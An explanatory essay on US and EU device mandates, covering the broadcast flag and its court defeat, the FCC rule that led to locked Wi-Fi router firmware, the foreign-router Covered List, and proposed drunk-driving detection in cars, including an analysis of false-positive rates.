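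Section 1201(k) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) made a copy control compulsory in analogue video recorders. Film distributors were already using a technique from the company Macrovision, which added strong pulses to the video signal outside the visible picture. Most recorders had an automatic gain control circuit, which turned down signals that were too strong. The pulses caused this circuit to turn the signal down unnecessarily, so a copied tape came out dim and unstable, while a television showed the original normally.

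From April 2000, new consumer VHS recorders had to react to the pulses this way. Most of them already did, so the law mainly stopped manufacturers from designing recorders that ignored the pulses. Congress also barred studios from using the technique on ordinary broadcasts, though they could use it on pay-per-view films and prerecorded tapes. The last known maker of VHS recorders ended production in 2016, so the requirement now applies to almost no devices.

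### The Hollings bill

In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. It would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" without built-in copy protection. The definition included hardware and software that could copy, play or display copyrighted works in digital form, or retrieve them for another device to play. It covered nearly every computer and phone, and a great deal of software. The bill is probably the nearest American precedent for universal compute controls.

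The bill left the choice of technology to device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups, who would have had a year to agree on a security standard. If they failed, the FCC would have written one. Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, had urged the committee to act, while Leslie Vadasz of Intel had warned that a government standard would slow innovation and make computers less useful. The computer industry had been able to ignore the 1992 law on audio recorders, but this bill would have given the government control over part of how computers were designed. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, also opposed the bill, and it never left Hollings's committee.

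### How the flag worked

The flag was a smaller project that began in the industry. From November 2001 to June 2002, more than 80 representatives of film, electronics, computer, cable and broadcasting companies met to discuss it. They agreed on the marker but not on who should approve protection technologies or which devices in a home should be able to share a programme. The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), and five electronics companies then sent the government their own draft. The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) adopted parts of the draft for products made from 1 July 2005.

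Stations could choose to mark a programme for protection by adding the flag, a short piece of data, to the tables sent with a digital broadcast to describe its contents. The programme stayed unencrypted, so existing televisions could still show it.

Receivers had no such choice. The rule applied to any product containing a demodulator, the component that turns the incoming radio signal into a stream of data. The product had to look for the flag and, if it was there, restrict where the programme went next. A manufacturer could not get around this by leaving out the search, because nearly the same restrictions applied to programmes the product had not checked. The rule's text, as the FCC published it, allowed these outputs for a flagged programme:

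| Output | Condition |
|---|---|
| Analogue connection | None |
| Signal in the same format as a digital broadcast or cable channel | The flag had to stay in the signal |
| Digital connection | The FCC had to have approved its protection technology |
| Another device | The receiver had to keep sole control over access, for example by encryption |
| Unprotected digital connection from a computer to a monitor | No more than 350,000 pixels a frame and 30 frames a second |

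Viewers could still record, but a digital recording had to use a method that the FCC had approved or that tied the recording to the machine that made it. A viewer could record a film and watch it again on the same machine, but could not send a friend an ordinary copy of the file. The FCC conceded that a DVD made on a compliant recorder would not play on older DVD players.

Under one part of the studios' proposal, a technology would count as approved if three major studios or broadcast groups, at least two of them studios, used or approved it. The FCC was uneasy about giving one industry that much control and decided to rule on applications itself for the time being. In August 2004 it approved 13 technologies, including one from TiVo, a maker of digital video recorders, that the studios and the National Football League had opposed.

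Finally, the product had to resist alteration. The studios asked for protection strong enough to stop an expert, but the FCC required only that "an ordinary user" with widely available tools be unable to defeat it. The FCC's list of such tools included screwdrivers and soldering irons, but also debuggers and decompilers, which are programs for examining how other software works, so its ordinary user was fairly skilled. The FCC also required manufacturers of bare demodulators to sell only to buyers who had promised in writing to follow the rule, to keep the parts out of non-compliant products.

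Anyone could get around the flag by taking the picture from an analogue output and converting it back to digital form, a gap engineers called the "analogue hole". Both the MPAA and the FCC described the flag as a "speed bump" that would stop most people. The FCC pointed to DVDs, which brought the studios a record $11.6 billion in 2002 even though hackers had broken their encryption.

### Why it reached computers

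The FCC applied the rule to computers too, because a computer with a tuner card can receive television. It reasoned that exempting computers would defeat the whole system. This is hard to dispute, since anyone who wanted to put programmes on the internet would then use a computer.

Computers are harder to restrict than televisions because owners choose the software and can open the case. The rule therefore regulated connections inside the machine. A tuner card was not allowed to send a programme to the computer's software in unencrypted, compressed form over a connection that users could easily reach, such as a standard expansion slot. To accommodate older equipment, the rule allowed unprotected connections to monitors, but only at about a sixth of the pixels in a full high-definition frame.

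The rule was hardest to reconcile with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. GNU Radio, an open-source project, could demodulate signals in software, turning a computer with a general radio receiver into a television tuner. According to TV Technology's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation*, the rule would cover GNU Radio when it recorded a broadcast to a hard disk.

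A developer could add a check for the flag to an open-source tuner, but a user could delete the check and rebuild the program. EFF's *FNPRM Comments* argued that the rule would therefore probably make open-source tuners "per se unlawful", however developers wrote them. A company can meet such a requirement by signing its firmware, but an open-source project that did the same would stop its users from running their own modified versions.

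The FCC asked for further comment on the problem but kept the 2005 deadline. Its rule restricted sale and distribution, so a hobbyist could perhaps have written a tuner for private use. Sharing the code, as open-source projects do, would have been much riskier.

### The case for and against the flag

The studios' main argument was economic. A digital copy is as good as the original, and broadcasters had to send their programmes unencrypted. If viewers put a new episode on the internet the night it aired, the studio would lose later sales to other channels and countries. Studios and broadcasters said that without protection the best programmes would move to pay television, and people who relied on an aerial would be left with the rest.

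Opponents replied that nobody could yet share high-definition television online in any quantity. One commenter estimated that uploading an hour of it could take four days on an ordinary home connection. The MPAA predicted that within a few years a high-definition film would take less time to download than to watch. The FCC accepted that the threat was "not imminent" but wanted to act before people bought many more receivers that ignored the flag. It thought that at some point too many of these receivers would be in use for a new rule to matter.

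The MPAA was right about connection speeds. The prediction about programmes has proved less accurate, since the networks kept broadcasting major sports and prime-time series in high definition after the court struck down the flag. Many expensive dramas did move to cable and streaming, but subscription income is enough to explain that.

Libraries worried about the rule's effect on teaching, archiving and fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The American Foundation for the Blind feared that the rule would obstruct people who modify equipment to make it accessible. The FCC correctly answered that it was not changing copyright law, but a receiver cannot distinguish a lawful excerpt from an unlawful one, so it could still block a teacher from sharing a clip legally. Commissioners Copps and Adelstein dissented in part because stations could put the flag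 even on works in the public domain. Copps also objected to its use on news.

Device makers disagreed about the flag. Thomson and Zenith expected it to cost them very little, and the Consumer Electronics Association said it would not object as long as people could still make copies. Philips opposed the rule and disputed the FCC's authority to make it.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Congress had already rejected such a mandate. Under a clause in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, nothing in the relevant section requires electronics makers to design products that respond to any particular copy protection. EFF's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commissions*, a summary of the challengers' case, took this as a sign that Congress had considered this type of mandate and declined to adopt it. The FCC read the clause as a limit on that section alone, and cited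 the requirement for video recorders in 1201(k) as evidence that the Act did not rule out mandates. The FCC's reading fits the wording better, but 1201(k) also shows that Congress could write a copy-control mandate when it wanted one, and it had not written one for digital television.

### American Library Association v. FCC

Nine library, consumer and civil-liberties groups sued, including Public Knowledge, EFF and Consumers Union. Public Knowledge's announcement of the ruling lists the others.

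The groups first had to prove standing by showing that the rule would probably harm at least one of their members. The FCC did not contest their standing, but the MPAA, which had joined the case on the FCC's side, did. After hearing arguments, the court asked for more evidence, and the groups sent 13 sworn statements. One came from a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose staff helped a professor put short, password-protected clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for a distance-learning course. Nobody disputed that this was lawful.

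The MPAA argued that manufacturers would be to blame for any harm if they failed to develop an approved way of sending such clips. Judge Edwards, writing for a unanimous court, called this argument "specious". The library had standing because it could share the clips without the rule and probably could not with it.

The larger question was whether the FCC had the power to make the rule. The agency could cite no law that specifically authorised the rule, so it relied on "ancillary jurisdiction", a power to regulate matters that Congress has not expressly assigned to it. The Supreme Court had developed this doctrine in cases about cable television. The doctrine requires that the subject fall within the FCC's general authority over interstate communication by wire or radio, and that the regulation be reasonably ancillary to a duty Congress has given the agency.

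The FCC argued that it met both conditions. It said its authority covered televisions because the Communications Act of 1934 defines radio communication to include the "apparatus" incidental to a transmission, and a television is apparatus for receiving transmissions. It also said the flag would help it carry out its duty from Congress to move the country to digital television, by giving studios the confidence to supply good programmes.

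The court rejected the first part of this argument, so it did not need to consider the second. Edwards held that the definition covers a receiver only while it is receiving. The flag controlled what the owner could do with a programme after receiving it, when, in the court's view, the communication was over. It did not affect how a station sent the programme or whether a television could pick it up. If someone recorded a concert on Monday and tried to send it to a relative on Tuesday, the rule would regulate a file on a disk.

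A case about the Sears Tower in Chicago supported this reading. In the early 1970s, residents asked the FCC to intervene because the planned skyscraper would cause ghost images on nearby televisions. The FCC said it had no jurisdiction over the building, and another appeals court agreed, holding that an activity does not fall under the FCC's authority merely because it affects broadcasts. Edwards also cited laws that gave the FCC specific powers over receivers, including the All-Channel Receiver Act and a 1982 law on radio interference. Congress would hardly have needed to pass these laws if the FCC already had general power over receivers.

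The line between receiving a programme and using it is less clear than the opinion suggests. A television would read the flag during the broadcast and could block an output while the programme was still on the air. But the FCC's reasoning had no clear limit and could have justified rules on almost anything a computer does with a file that once arrived by radio. The FCC admitted that in seventy years it had never claimed ancillary power over receiving equipment after a transmission had ended. Even Commissioner Abernathy, who voted for the flag, had wondered whether the decision belonged to Congress and had hoped that a court would review it before it took effect.

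The judges ruled only that Congress had not given the FCC the power to require a broadcast flag. They did not decide whether the rule conflicted with copyright law or rested on too little evidence. Because the ruling did not limit Congress's own power, Congress could have revived the flag by passing a law that authorised it, as it had done for the V-chip.

### Attempts in Congress

The studios asked Congress for legislation. In November 2005 a House subcommittee held a hearing on draft bills that would have authorised the television flag, created a similar one for digital radio and dealt with the analogue hole. The next month James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill on the analogue hole. It would have required devices that digitise analogue video to detect and obey copy-control signals, but it never left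 committee.

The flag came closest to passing in 2006, when Senator Ted Stevens put versions for television and radio into a large telecommunications bill. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 15 votes to 7 in June, but the full Senate never voted on it. The main obstacle was a dispute over network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The flag may therefore have had enough support to pass in a different bill. People kept buying digital receivers that ignored the flag, which made a new mandate less useful every year. The FCC deleted the defunct rule from its regulations in 2011.

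### Encryption in ATSC 3.0

Broadcasters later obtained much of the control the flag was meant to provide through private means. In November 2017 the FCC allowed stations to begin using ATSC 3.0, a newer broadcasting standard that the industry markets as NextGen TV. Older televisions cannot receive it, so the FCC generally required stations that adopted it to keep transmitting their main channel in the older format.

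Many stations encrypt their ATSC 3.0 signals. A device can decrypt them only with credentials from the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a private body that broadcasters created. The A3SA issues these credentials only to manufacturers that accept its licence terms. No government rule requires a television to contain the technology, so this private control is not a device mandate. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act supports it by generally forbidding people to break such encryption or sell tools for doing so.

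The flag needed a mandate because any receiver could show the programme, even one not built to recognise the flag. If the programme is encrypted, however, a manufacturer that refuses the terms for decrypting it cannot make a product that shows it. The FCC considered encryption in 2003 and rejected it, mainly because it would have made existing televisions obsolete. ATSC 3.0 weakened that objection, because viewers needed new equipment for it anyway and could keep watching the older broadcasts in the meantime.

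In February 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters asked the FCC to end those older broadcasts in the 55 largest markets by February 2028 and everywhere else two years later. In October 2025 the FCC proposed to let each station decide when to end them. It also asked for comment on encryption and on whether new televisions should have to include ATSC 3.0 tuners. A tuner requirement would be a true device mandate, and combined with encrypted broadcasts it would push nearly every television maker to accept the A3SA's licence.

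The FCC was still considering its next move in August 2026 (Kurz, 2026, *Will FreeCast Announcement Muddy the ATSC 3.0 R&O Waters?*). The timing of the ATSC 3.0 transition was still in dispute in late September, when *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies* (Winslow, 2026) described an analysis that compared a transition with no required date to ones with earlier or later target dates. The 2005 ruling would probably not stop the FCC from restricting encryption, because encryption changes the transmission itself, which the agency clearly has authority to regulate.

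In 2026 the argument turned to emergency alerts. Weigel Broadcasting, which owns television stations, claimed that NextGen TV threatened the emergency alert system. The A3SA answered that the problems came from how two devices had implemented the copy protection (Winslow, 2026, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*). SiliconDust, which makes tuners for home networks, then asked that stations turn off encryption during a nationwide test of the system. It told the FCC that stations had the time and ability to do so (Kurz, 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). The AWARN Alliance, a group that promotes emergency alerts over ATSC 3.0, called the request "inappropriate". Three services turned encryption off for the test, and most of the others left it on (Radio & Television Business Report, 2026, *Silicondust*).

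## Radio rules and locked router firmware

The FCC lost the broadcast flag case because it had tried to control what receivers did after a transmission ended. Wi-Fi routers transmit, and Congress has expressly allowed the FCC to regulate equipment that can cause radio interference. In 2014 the agency used this power to make manufacturers protect the software of every Wi-Fi device that works in the 5 GHz band. The rule, which is still in force, was meant to protect weather radar, but some manufacturers complied by preventing owners from replacing any of a router's firmware.

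### Interference with weather radar

The hardware in a Wi-Fi device can usually transmit on more frequencies than the law allows, and software keeps it within the limits. FCC investigators found that most 5 GHz devices could tune from the 4 GHz range to almost 6 GHz (*First Report and Order*, 2014). A manufacturer can therefore sell the same hardware in many countries and use a country setting to select the local limits on frequency and power.

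The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs weather radars near airports at 5.6 to 5.65 GHz. When the FCC opened those frequencies to Wi-Fi in 2003, it required devices using them to have dynamic frequency selection. A device with this function checks for radar before it transmits. If it detects radar, it must change channels or stop transmitting.

In early 2009 the FAA reported interference with its radars, which government engineers traced to 5 GHz wireless equipment. Most of the devices were approved only for a higher band, starting at 5.725 GHz, but operators had changed their software settings and run them at high power in elevated places. For example, an internet provider might mount a transmitter on a tower and retune it to 5.6 GHz to avoid a crowded channel. The transmitter would then use the radar's frequency without first checking for radar signals.

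Between 2010 and 2013 the FCC brought cases against at least eleven companies, including AT&T, Towerstream, Skybeam and Utah Broadband. Nearly all involved devices operating outside the terms of their approval. The FCC attributed no case to equipment working as approved, but it found that some approved models let users turn off radar detection.

The interference was well documented, but the known offenders were mostly businesses with outdoor equipment. In 2012 the FCC published a warning about the problem, aimed mainly at wireless internet providers. It nevertheless decided to regulate every 5 GHz device, because anyone could reprogramme one to transmit outside its approved range.

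### The 2014 rule

Congress had ordered the FCC to open a proceeding on Wi-Fi in the 5 GHz band, according to the Federal Register notice, but the FCC added the software requirement itself. In March 2014 it told manufacturers to take steps to prevent unauthorised software changes. An engineering standards group wanted to limit the requirement to devices that control a network, such as routers. The FCC also included devices that connect to them, such as phones and laptops, because someone could reprogram those to act as routers.

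The FCC let manufacturers choose their own method, which they had to describe when they applied for equipment authorisation. It thought that a fixed security standard would burden companies and hold back better techniques. It also declined to require three other features:

| Proposed feature | Supporters included | Why the FCC declined |
|---|---|---|
| The device stops working if anyone alters its software | National Association of Broadcasters; Cisco, for the radar bands only | Costly, and unnecessary if the software was secure |
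| The device transmits a code that identifies it | National Association of Broadcasters | It would help to trace interference but not prevent it |
| The device's location determines which frequencies it may use, based on a database of radars | National Association of Broadcasters; Shared Spectrum, a radio technology company | Too expensive for the added benefit |

The first feature would have been a kill switch that the device triggered without a remote command. The FCC said it might reconsider the identifying code if interference continued.

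New models had to comply from June 2015, and companies could not sell older models after June 2016, according to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2015). Devices already installed were exempt for as long as they lasted. A company that broke the rules risked a penalty of $16,000 to $160,000 for each violation or each day it continued.

### The question about DD-WRT

Some owners replace their router's firmware with a free alternative, such as DD-WRT or OpenWrt. Volunteers maintain these programs and often keep issuing security fixes after the manufacturer has stopped. Installing new firmware is called "flashing" the device.

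In March 2015 the FCC's *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* required manufacturers of U-NII devices, its name for unlicensed equipment in the 5 GHz band, to describe their software security in their applications for approval. They had to explain how they ensured that "only properly authenticated software" ran on the device and that nobody could easily push the radio beyond its approved limits. They also had to say how the device was "protected from 'flashing' and the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT".

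The FCC suggested public-key methods, such as signed firmware, but did not require them. It gave an example of weak security in which manufacturers distributed firmware with no authentication, which left devices open to flashing.

Manufacturers had good reason to treat this guidance as a rule, though it was not itself one. A company might not get its router approved if it admitted that users could easily install DD-WRT on it.

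### Why manufacturers locked the whole device

The FCC wanted to protect a few radio settings, and most of what DD-WRT changes has nothing to do with them. But a typical home router keeps all its software in one package, including the operating system, firewall, settings page and radio driver. Hackaday's *FCC Clears the Air with Wi-Fi Software Updates* (2015) blamed highly integrated chips and cost-cutting by manufacturers for the risk that locking the radio would lock everything else.

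Router makers could have put the limits in the radio chip, which would then have blocked illegal frequencies whatever software was running. Owners could then have replaced the rest of the firmware safely. But router makers generally buy their chips from other firms, so they would have needed a supplier to change its design.

Signing all of a router's firmware, so that the router rejected anything without the signature, was cheaper than locking only the radio software. It needed no new chip and gave the manufacturer a simple answer to the FCC's question about third-party firmware such as DD-WRT. It also stopped owners from fixing flaws in the firewall themselves. The FCC had let manufacturers choose the method to spare them expense, and because it did not require them to leave the other software replaceable, they had little reason to pay more to lock only the radio software.

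### The FCC's clarification

Later in 2015 the FCC proposed broader rules on changing the software of approved radio devices. The Register's *America's crackdown on open-source Wi-Fi router firmware* (2015) reported that manufacturers would have to "specify which parties will be authorized to make software changes", and that other parties would need their own certification. The proposal also covered phones and laptops. Officials told critics to read the March guidance in the context of the rules, according to an article reposted by the prpl Foundation (2015), but the question about DD-WRT looked very much like a ban.

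Thousands of people sent comments, more than 1,000 of them through a website that EFF ran with a coalition called Save WiFi. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Joins Comment to FCC on ET Docket No. 15-170* (2015) reproduces a joint comment filed by the developers of OpenWrt and DD-WRT and two open-source organisations. The signatories accepted that the FCC had to protect the radio spectrum, but asked it to weigh this against experimentation by law-abiding users and offered to help write a better policy.

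On 12 November 2015 the FCC's chief engineer, Knapp, responded in *Clearing the Air on Wi-Fi Software Updates* that the agency had not been "mandating wholesale blocking of Open Source firmware modifications" (Knapp, 2015). The FCC issued new guidance the same day and, as iFixit noted, removed the reference to DD-WRT.

Some critics thought the FCC's new guidance changed little. Meinrath (2015), in *New WiFi firmware guidance from FCC*, argued that the agency was still blocking open-source software and "entirely legal tinkering". He objected to requiring devices to be incapable of illegal use, which is much broader than punishing people who use them illegally.

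At least one later application supports him. In *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, a form completed under a newer version of the guidance, a manufacturer stated that its Wi-Fi driver was part of the system firmware, in memory that third parties could not access. One form cannot show how common this was. But the manufacturer still had to protect the radio, and locking all the firmware remained an acceptable way to do so.

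### The TP-Link settlement

In August 2016 the FCC settled a case with TP-Link, a Chinese router maker. Several of its models had a setting that let users exceed the approved power on certain Wi-Fi channels, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. Users could do this by changing the country code. TP-Link agreed to stop selling the routers with that setting, adopt a compliance programme and pay $200,000. The fine was towards the high end for this kind of violation, according to CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016).

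The violation was in the 2.4 GHz band, which the 2014 rule did not cover, and it came from TP-Link's own firmware. But the settlement recorded that TP-Link had blocked third-party software to meet the 5 GHz requirements, as Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers* explains. TP-Link promised to work with open-source developers and chip manufacturers so that customers could install such software. It also had to investigate security methods that would allow this and still satisfy the FCC.

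Next TV's *FCC Settles WiFi Router Power Investigation* quotes the FCC's head of enforcement as saying manufacturers must have "reasonable safeguards to protect radio parameters". This was a much narrower demand than the March 2015 guidance had implied.

In the settlement, TP-Link promised only to work with developers and investigate solutions, which it could do without ever selling an open router. EFF nonetheless welcomed this as a win and said that TP-Link would have to allow third-party firmware. The settlement bound only TP-Link, and the FCC did not change its rules to stop other manufacturers from locking their devices. Still, the case is good evidence that the lock was an effect of the 2014 rule, since the FCC recorded it in the settlement.

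### The European clause

The EU included a similar requirement in its Radio Equipment Directive of 2014. Under Article 3(3)(i), a device must have features that stop users from loading software that could make it break the radio rules. But the clause applies only to products that the European Commission names in a further law, called a delegated act.

By March 2026 the Commission had not activated the clause for any product. It had asked for evidence in April 2025 and planned a regulation for the second quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Activation of EU rules on radio equipment for reconfigurable radio systems* (2025). The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2026) still gave that date in March. The Commission had activated three other parts of Article 3(3), on cybersecurity, privacy and fraud, which took effect for certain devices in August 2025, according to Product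 Compliance Institute's *Cybersecurity* (2025).

Opponents had warned that the radio rules could conflict with router manufacturers' software licenses. Much router software uses versions of the GNU General Public License (GPL), and version 3 generally requires companies that sell consumer devices to let buyers install modified copies. FSFE, which campaigns for free software in Europe, cites a study in which the lawyer Till Jaeger concluded that Article 3(3)(i) is incompatible with version 3 and probably with version 2. If he is right, a manufacturer that used GPL software in a product covered by the clause could infringe copyright by obeying the radio rules, unless the Commission added an exception.

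ZVEI, the German electronics industry's association, thinks the clause would matter only for the small subset of devices that let software change their radio settings. But the FCC had found that most 5 GHz devices allowed this, so the clause's effect on ordinary routers will depend on how the European Commission defines the category. Under present EU rules, an owner who modifies a device for personal use does not have to get it approved again, but that would help little if the device rejected the new software.

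### Foreign-made routers

In the United States, equipment authorisation has since become a tool of national security. Under a 2020 law, the FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. In 2021 Congress ordered the FCC to refuse approval to anything on the list. At first the list covered equipment from particular companies, such as Huawei. The FCC added foreign-made drones in December 2025 and all foreign-made consumer routers on 23 March 2026, without a vote in Congress on either category.

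The router listing blocks new foreign-made models from the American market, but it is not a device mandate because it does not require any feature. A router designed in the United States and assembled abroad counts as foreign. Companies can keep selling models that the FCC had already approved. The security agencies pointed to hackers who had exploited flaws in home routers, including in the Salt Typhoon campaign, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

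The listing of foreign routers would also have stopped security updates for millions of devices already in people's homes. In October 2025 the FCC had barred manufacturers from changing listed equipment under its simplified procedures, which they normally use for firmware updates. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) waived that ban on the day of the listing, so manufacturers could continue to fix flaws and keep existing routers working until at least 1 March 2027.

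After meeting with industry representatives, the FCC extended the waiver to 2029, according to CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026). It also issued waivers for drones and, in July, for newly listed power inverters and robots. The October rule probably seemed reasonable when the list covered a few distrusted companies, but it was poorly suited to a list that covered nearly everyone's router.

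If these updates ended, the 2014 rule would make the harm worse. When a manufacturer had to stop issuing fixes, people with open routers could install OpenWrt, but people with locked ones would have to buy a new router or keep using the old one with known flaws. Most device mandates don't affect devices already in use, but control over updates lets a regulator affect devices that people bought years earlier.

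Hardware changes remain restricted. Verizon needed permission for its suppliers to replace scarce memory and discontinued parts, such as diodes and crystals, in routers the FCC had already approved. It received a one-year waiver in June, according to the FCC's *Verizon Communications Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). AT&T and the cable industry had obtained similar waivers.

Manufacturers can escape the listing with a conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. To apply, they must submit a "detailed time-bound plan" for making routers in the United States, according to the National Law Review. Few could avoid applying, since no consumer Wi-Fi router was wholly American-made (Hively, *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*, 2026). Netgear and Amazon's Eero received approvals for some models in April, and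 Telecompaper's *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up* reports that Asus received one for its whole consumer range. The government has thus used a procedure designed to prevent radio interference as a way to influence where companies build factories.

In July 2026 the FCC asked for comment on a permanent exception for basic updates and on making equipment approvals expire after a fixed term (*Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*). If approvals expired, manufacturers would have to seek new ones for products they were already selling, and the FCC could attach new conditions each time. The agency's permanent rules for older listed equipment were still pending in late October, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup*.

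## Impaired-driving prevention in new cars

Most American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had required carmakers to install either this kind of control, called an ignition interlock, or automatic protection such as airbags. Nearly all chose the interlock, which was cheaper.

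A sensor in the seat registered a person's weight, and the car would not start until that person buckled the belt. A dog or a heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also keep the car from starting. More people wore belts in these cars than in older ones, but the device infuriated drivers, and many disconnected it. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring the interlock. That ban is still law, so NHTSA can require seat-belt reminders but not interlocks.

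In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA, in section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, to require a device that detects drunk drivers and can stop them from driving. The statute binds NHTSA, but carmakers have no duty under it until the agency writes a rule. NHTSA had not proposed one by late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critic's column.

### What section 24220 requires

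In January 2019 a drunk driver killed a couple named Abbas and their three children. When the mother's sister, Rana Abbas Taylor, went to Washington to talk to lawmakers, a lobbyist for Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) promised her that the family would be the reason thousands of lives were saved, according to Roll Call's *Infrastructure law has a mandate for tech to stop drunk drivers* (2021). Section 24220 carries the family's name, and its supporters call it the HALT Act.

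The text, which the U.S. Code reprints as a note, allows two kinds of system, or a combination of them. The first must "passively monitor the performance of a driver" to accurately identify whether the driver may be impaired. The second must passively and accurately detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, which for this purpose is 0.08 grams per decilitre. Either system must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects a problem. The statute does not define "passively" or specify how accurate the systems must be.

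Congress also set a timetable:

| Date | Provision |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2024 | NHTSA must issue a final rule |
| 15 November 2027 | Latest date to which NHTSA may extend that deadline |
| Two to three years after the rule | Carmakers must comply |
| 15 November 2031 | If there is still no rule, NHTSA must explain why to Congress |

NHTSA can use the extension if a rule would not meet the tests for every federal car-safety standard, which must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". The agency must also report to Congress every year until it issues the rule. Section 24220 contains no penalty for missing the last deadline and no default standard that would take effect if NHTSA did not act. If the agency issued its rule on the last permitted day, the first cars required to have the equipment would be built between November 2029 and November 2030.

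Section 24220 does not mention remote shutdown, police access or the collection and sharing of data, so it neither authorizes nor forbids them. It also has no privacy clause, unlike Section 24209 of the same Act, which orders research on monitoring systems for distracted drivers and requires any rule that follows to include "appropriate privacy and data security safeguards".

### Breath, touch and cameras

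Courts already order many convicted drunk drivers to use an ignition interlock, which they must blow into before the car will start. NHTSA considers these devices effective, but they require the driver to act. Since 2008 the agency has worked with a non-profit coalition of carmakers on passive sensors, which would require no such action, in a programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS).

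One DADSS sensor tests the driver's breath. It shines infrared light through a sample of cabin air and measures alcohol and carbon dioxide by how much of the light each absorbs. Breath contains about a hundred times as much carbon dioxide as ordinary air, so the carbon dioxide reading shows how much cabin air has mixed with the breath. If the carbon dioxide concentration is a twentieth of that in undiluted breath, the sensor multiplies the alcohol reading by 20. The sensor also has to distinguish the driver's breath from the passengers', or it could stop a sober driver from taking drunk friends home.

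The other DADSS sensor, perhaps built into the start button, shines near-infrared light into the skin of a finger. Alcohol in the tissue absorbs some wavelengths more than others, so the reflected light indicates how much alcohol is present.

A third approach uses cameras and driving data to infer whether a driver is drunk. The system might combine where the driver is looking, how their face looks and how much the car wanders in its lane. Many new cars already have such cameras, but mostly to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. In a January 2024 notice, NHTSA said that distinguishing one kind of impairment from another was among the unsolved problems.

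NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, concludes that none of these systems is ready. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit. Several states are testing breath sensors in their own vehicles, but the driver has to blow toward the sensor. The report gives no measured error rate for any of the three approaches. It states that errors near the legal limit are still unacceptably frequent, and that NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim close to 99.9 per cent accuracy.

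NHTSA takes "passive" to mean that the system works without any direct action by the people in the car. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) urged the agency to accept anything that drivers would find an acceptable part of starting a trip. Under that reading, a quick puff towards the dashboard might qualify, and a sensor close to the ones the states are testing could be enough. Such a system would be easier to build, but every sober driver would have to do something new on every trip, which is what people hated about the belt interlock.

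NHTSA also needs a repeatable test, because carmakers must be able to know in advance whether a model will pass. The agency has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's breath and is considering a similar device for touch sensors. It has no production cars with built-in alcohol sensors, so it can't use them to study how the cabin affects the readings. Carmakers have little reason to install a sensor until they know what the test will be.

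A final problem is what the car should do after it detects a drunk driver. If the car has not moved yet, the system can keep it from moving. But a camera system that has to monitor the person's driving will usually detect impairment on the road, where stopping the car in its lane could cause a crash.

### The arithmetic of wrongful lockouts

Drivers are sober on nearly all trips, so even a small error rate would wrongly lock out a great many people. The number of wrongful lockouts equals the number of sober trips multiplied by the false-positive rate, the share of sober trips on which the system classifies the driver as drunk.

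NHTSA cites an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States. It also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. Subtracting one from the other leaves about 226.9 billion sober trips:

| Sober trips wrongly blocked | Wrongful lockouts a year | Wrongful lockouts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.27 billion | 6.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (99.9% accuracy) | 227 million | 620,000 |
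| 1 in 10,000 (99.99% accuracy) | 22.7 million | 62,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 227,000 | 620 |

A system that is 99.9 per cent accurate would cause roughly one wrongful lockout a year for every licensed driver in the country. It would also stop about 126.9 million drunk trips and miss 127,000. Nearly two-thirds of all lockouts would therefore involve a sober driver. The figure for drunk trips comes from self-reported survey data, so it is probably too low, and the true share of wrongful lockouts is probably somewhat smaller. These totals assume that every car has the system, which would take decades because the rule would not apply to cars already on the road.

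NHTSA's report uses the same 99.9 per cent example but puts the errors at "millions to tens of millions" a year. That is too low if each trip involves one check and the error rate is the same for everyone. But the rate may vary, because a sensor that measures alcohol is much more likely to mistake 0.07 for 0.08 than zero for 0.08, and most drivers have drunk nothing. If 1 per cent of trips involve a driver who has been drinking but is under the limit, and the sensor wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 of those trips and no others, it would wrongly block about 2.3 million trips a year, a hundredth of the figure in the table. A camera would not have this advantage, because a tired driver who has drunk nothing can look drunk.

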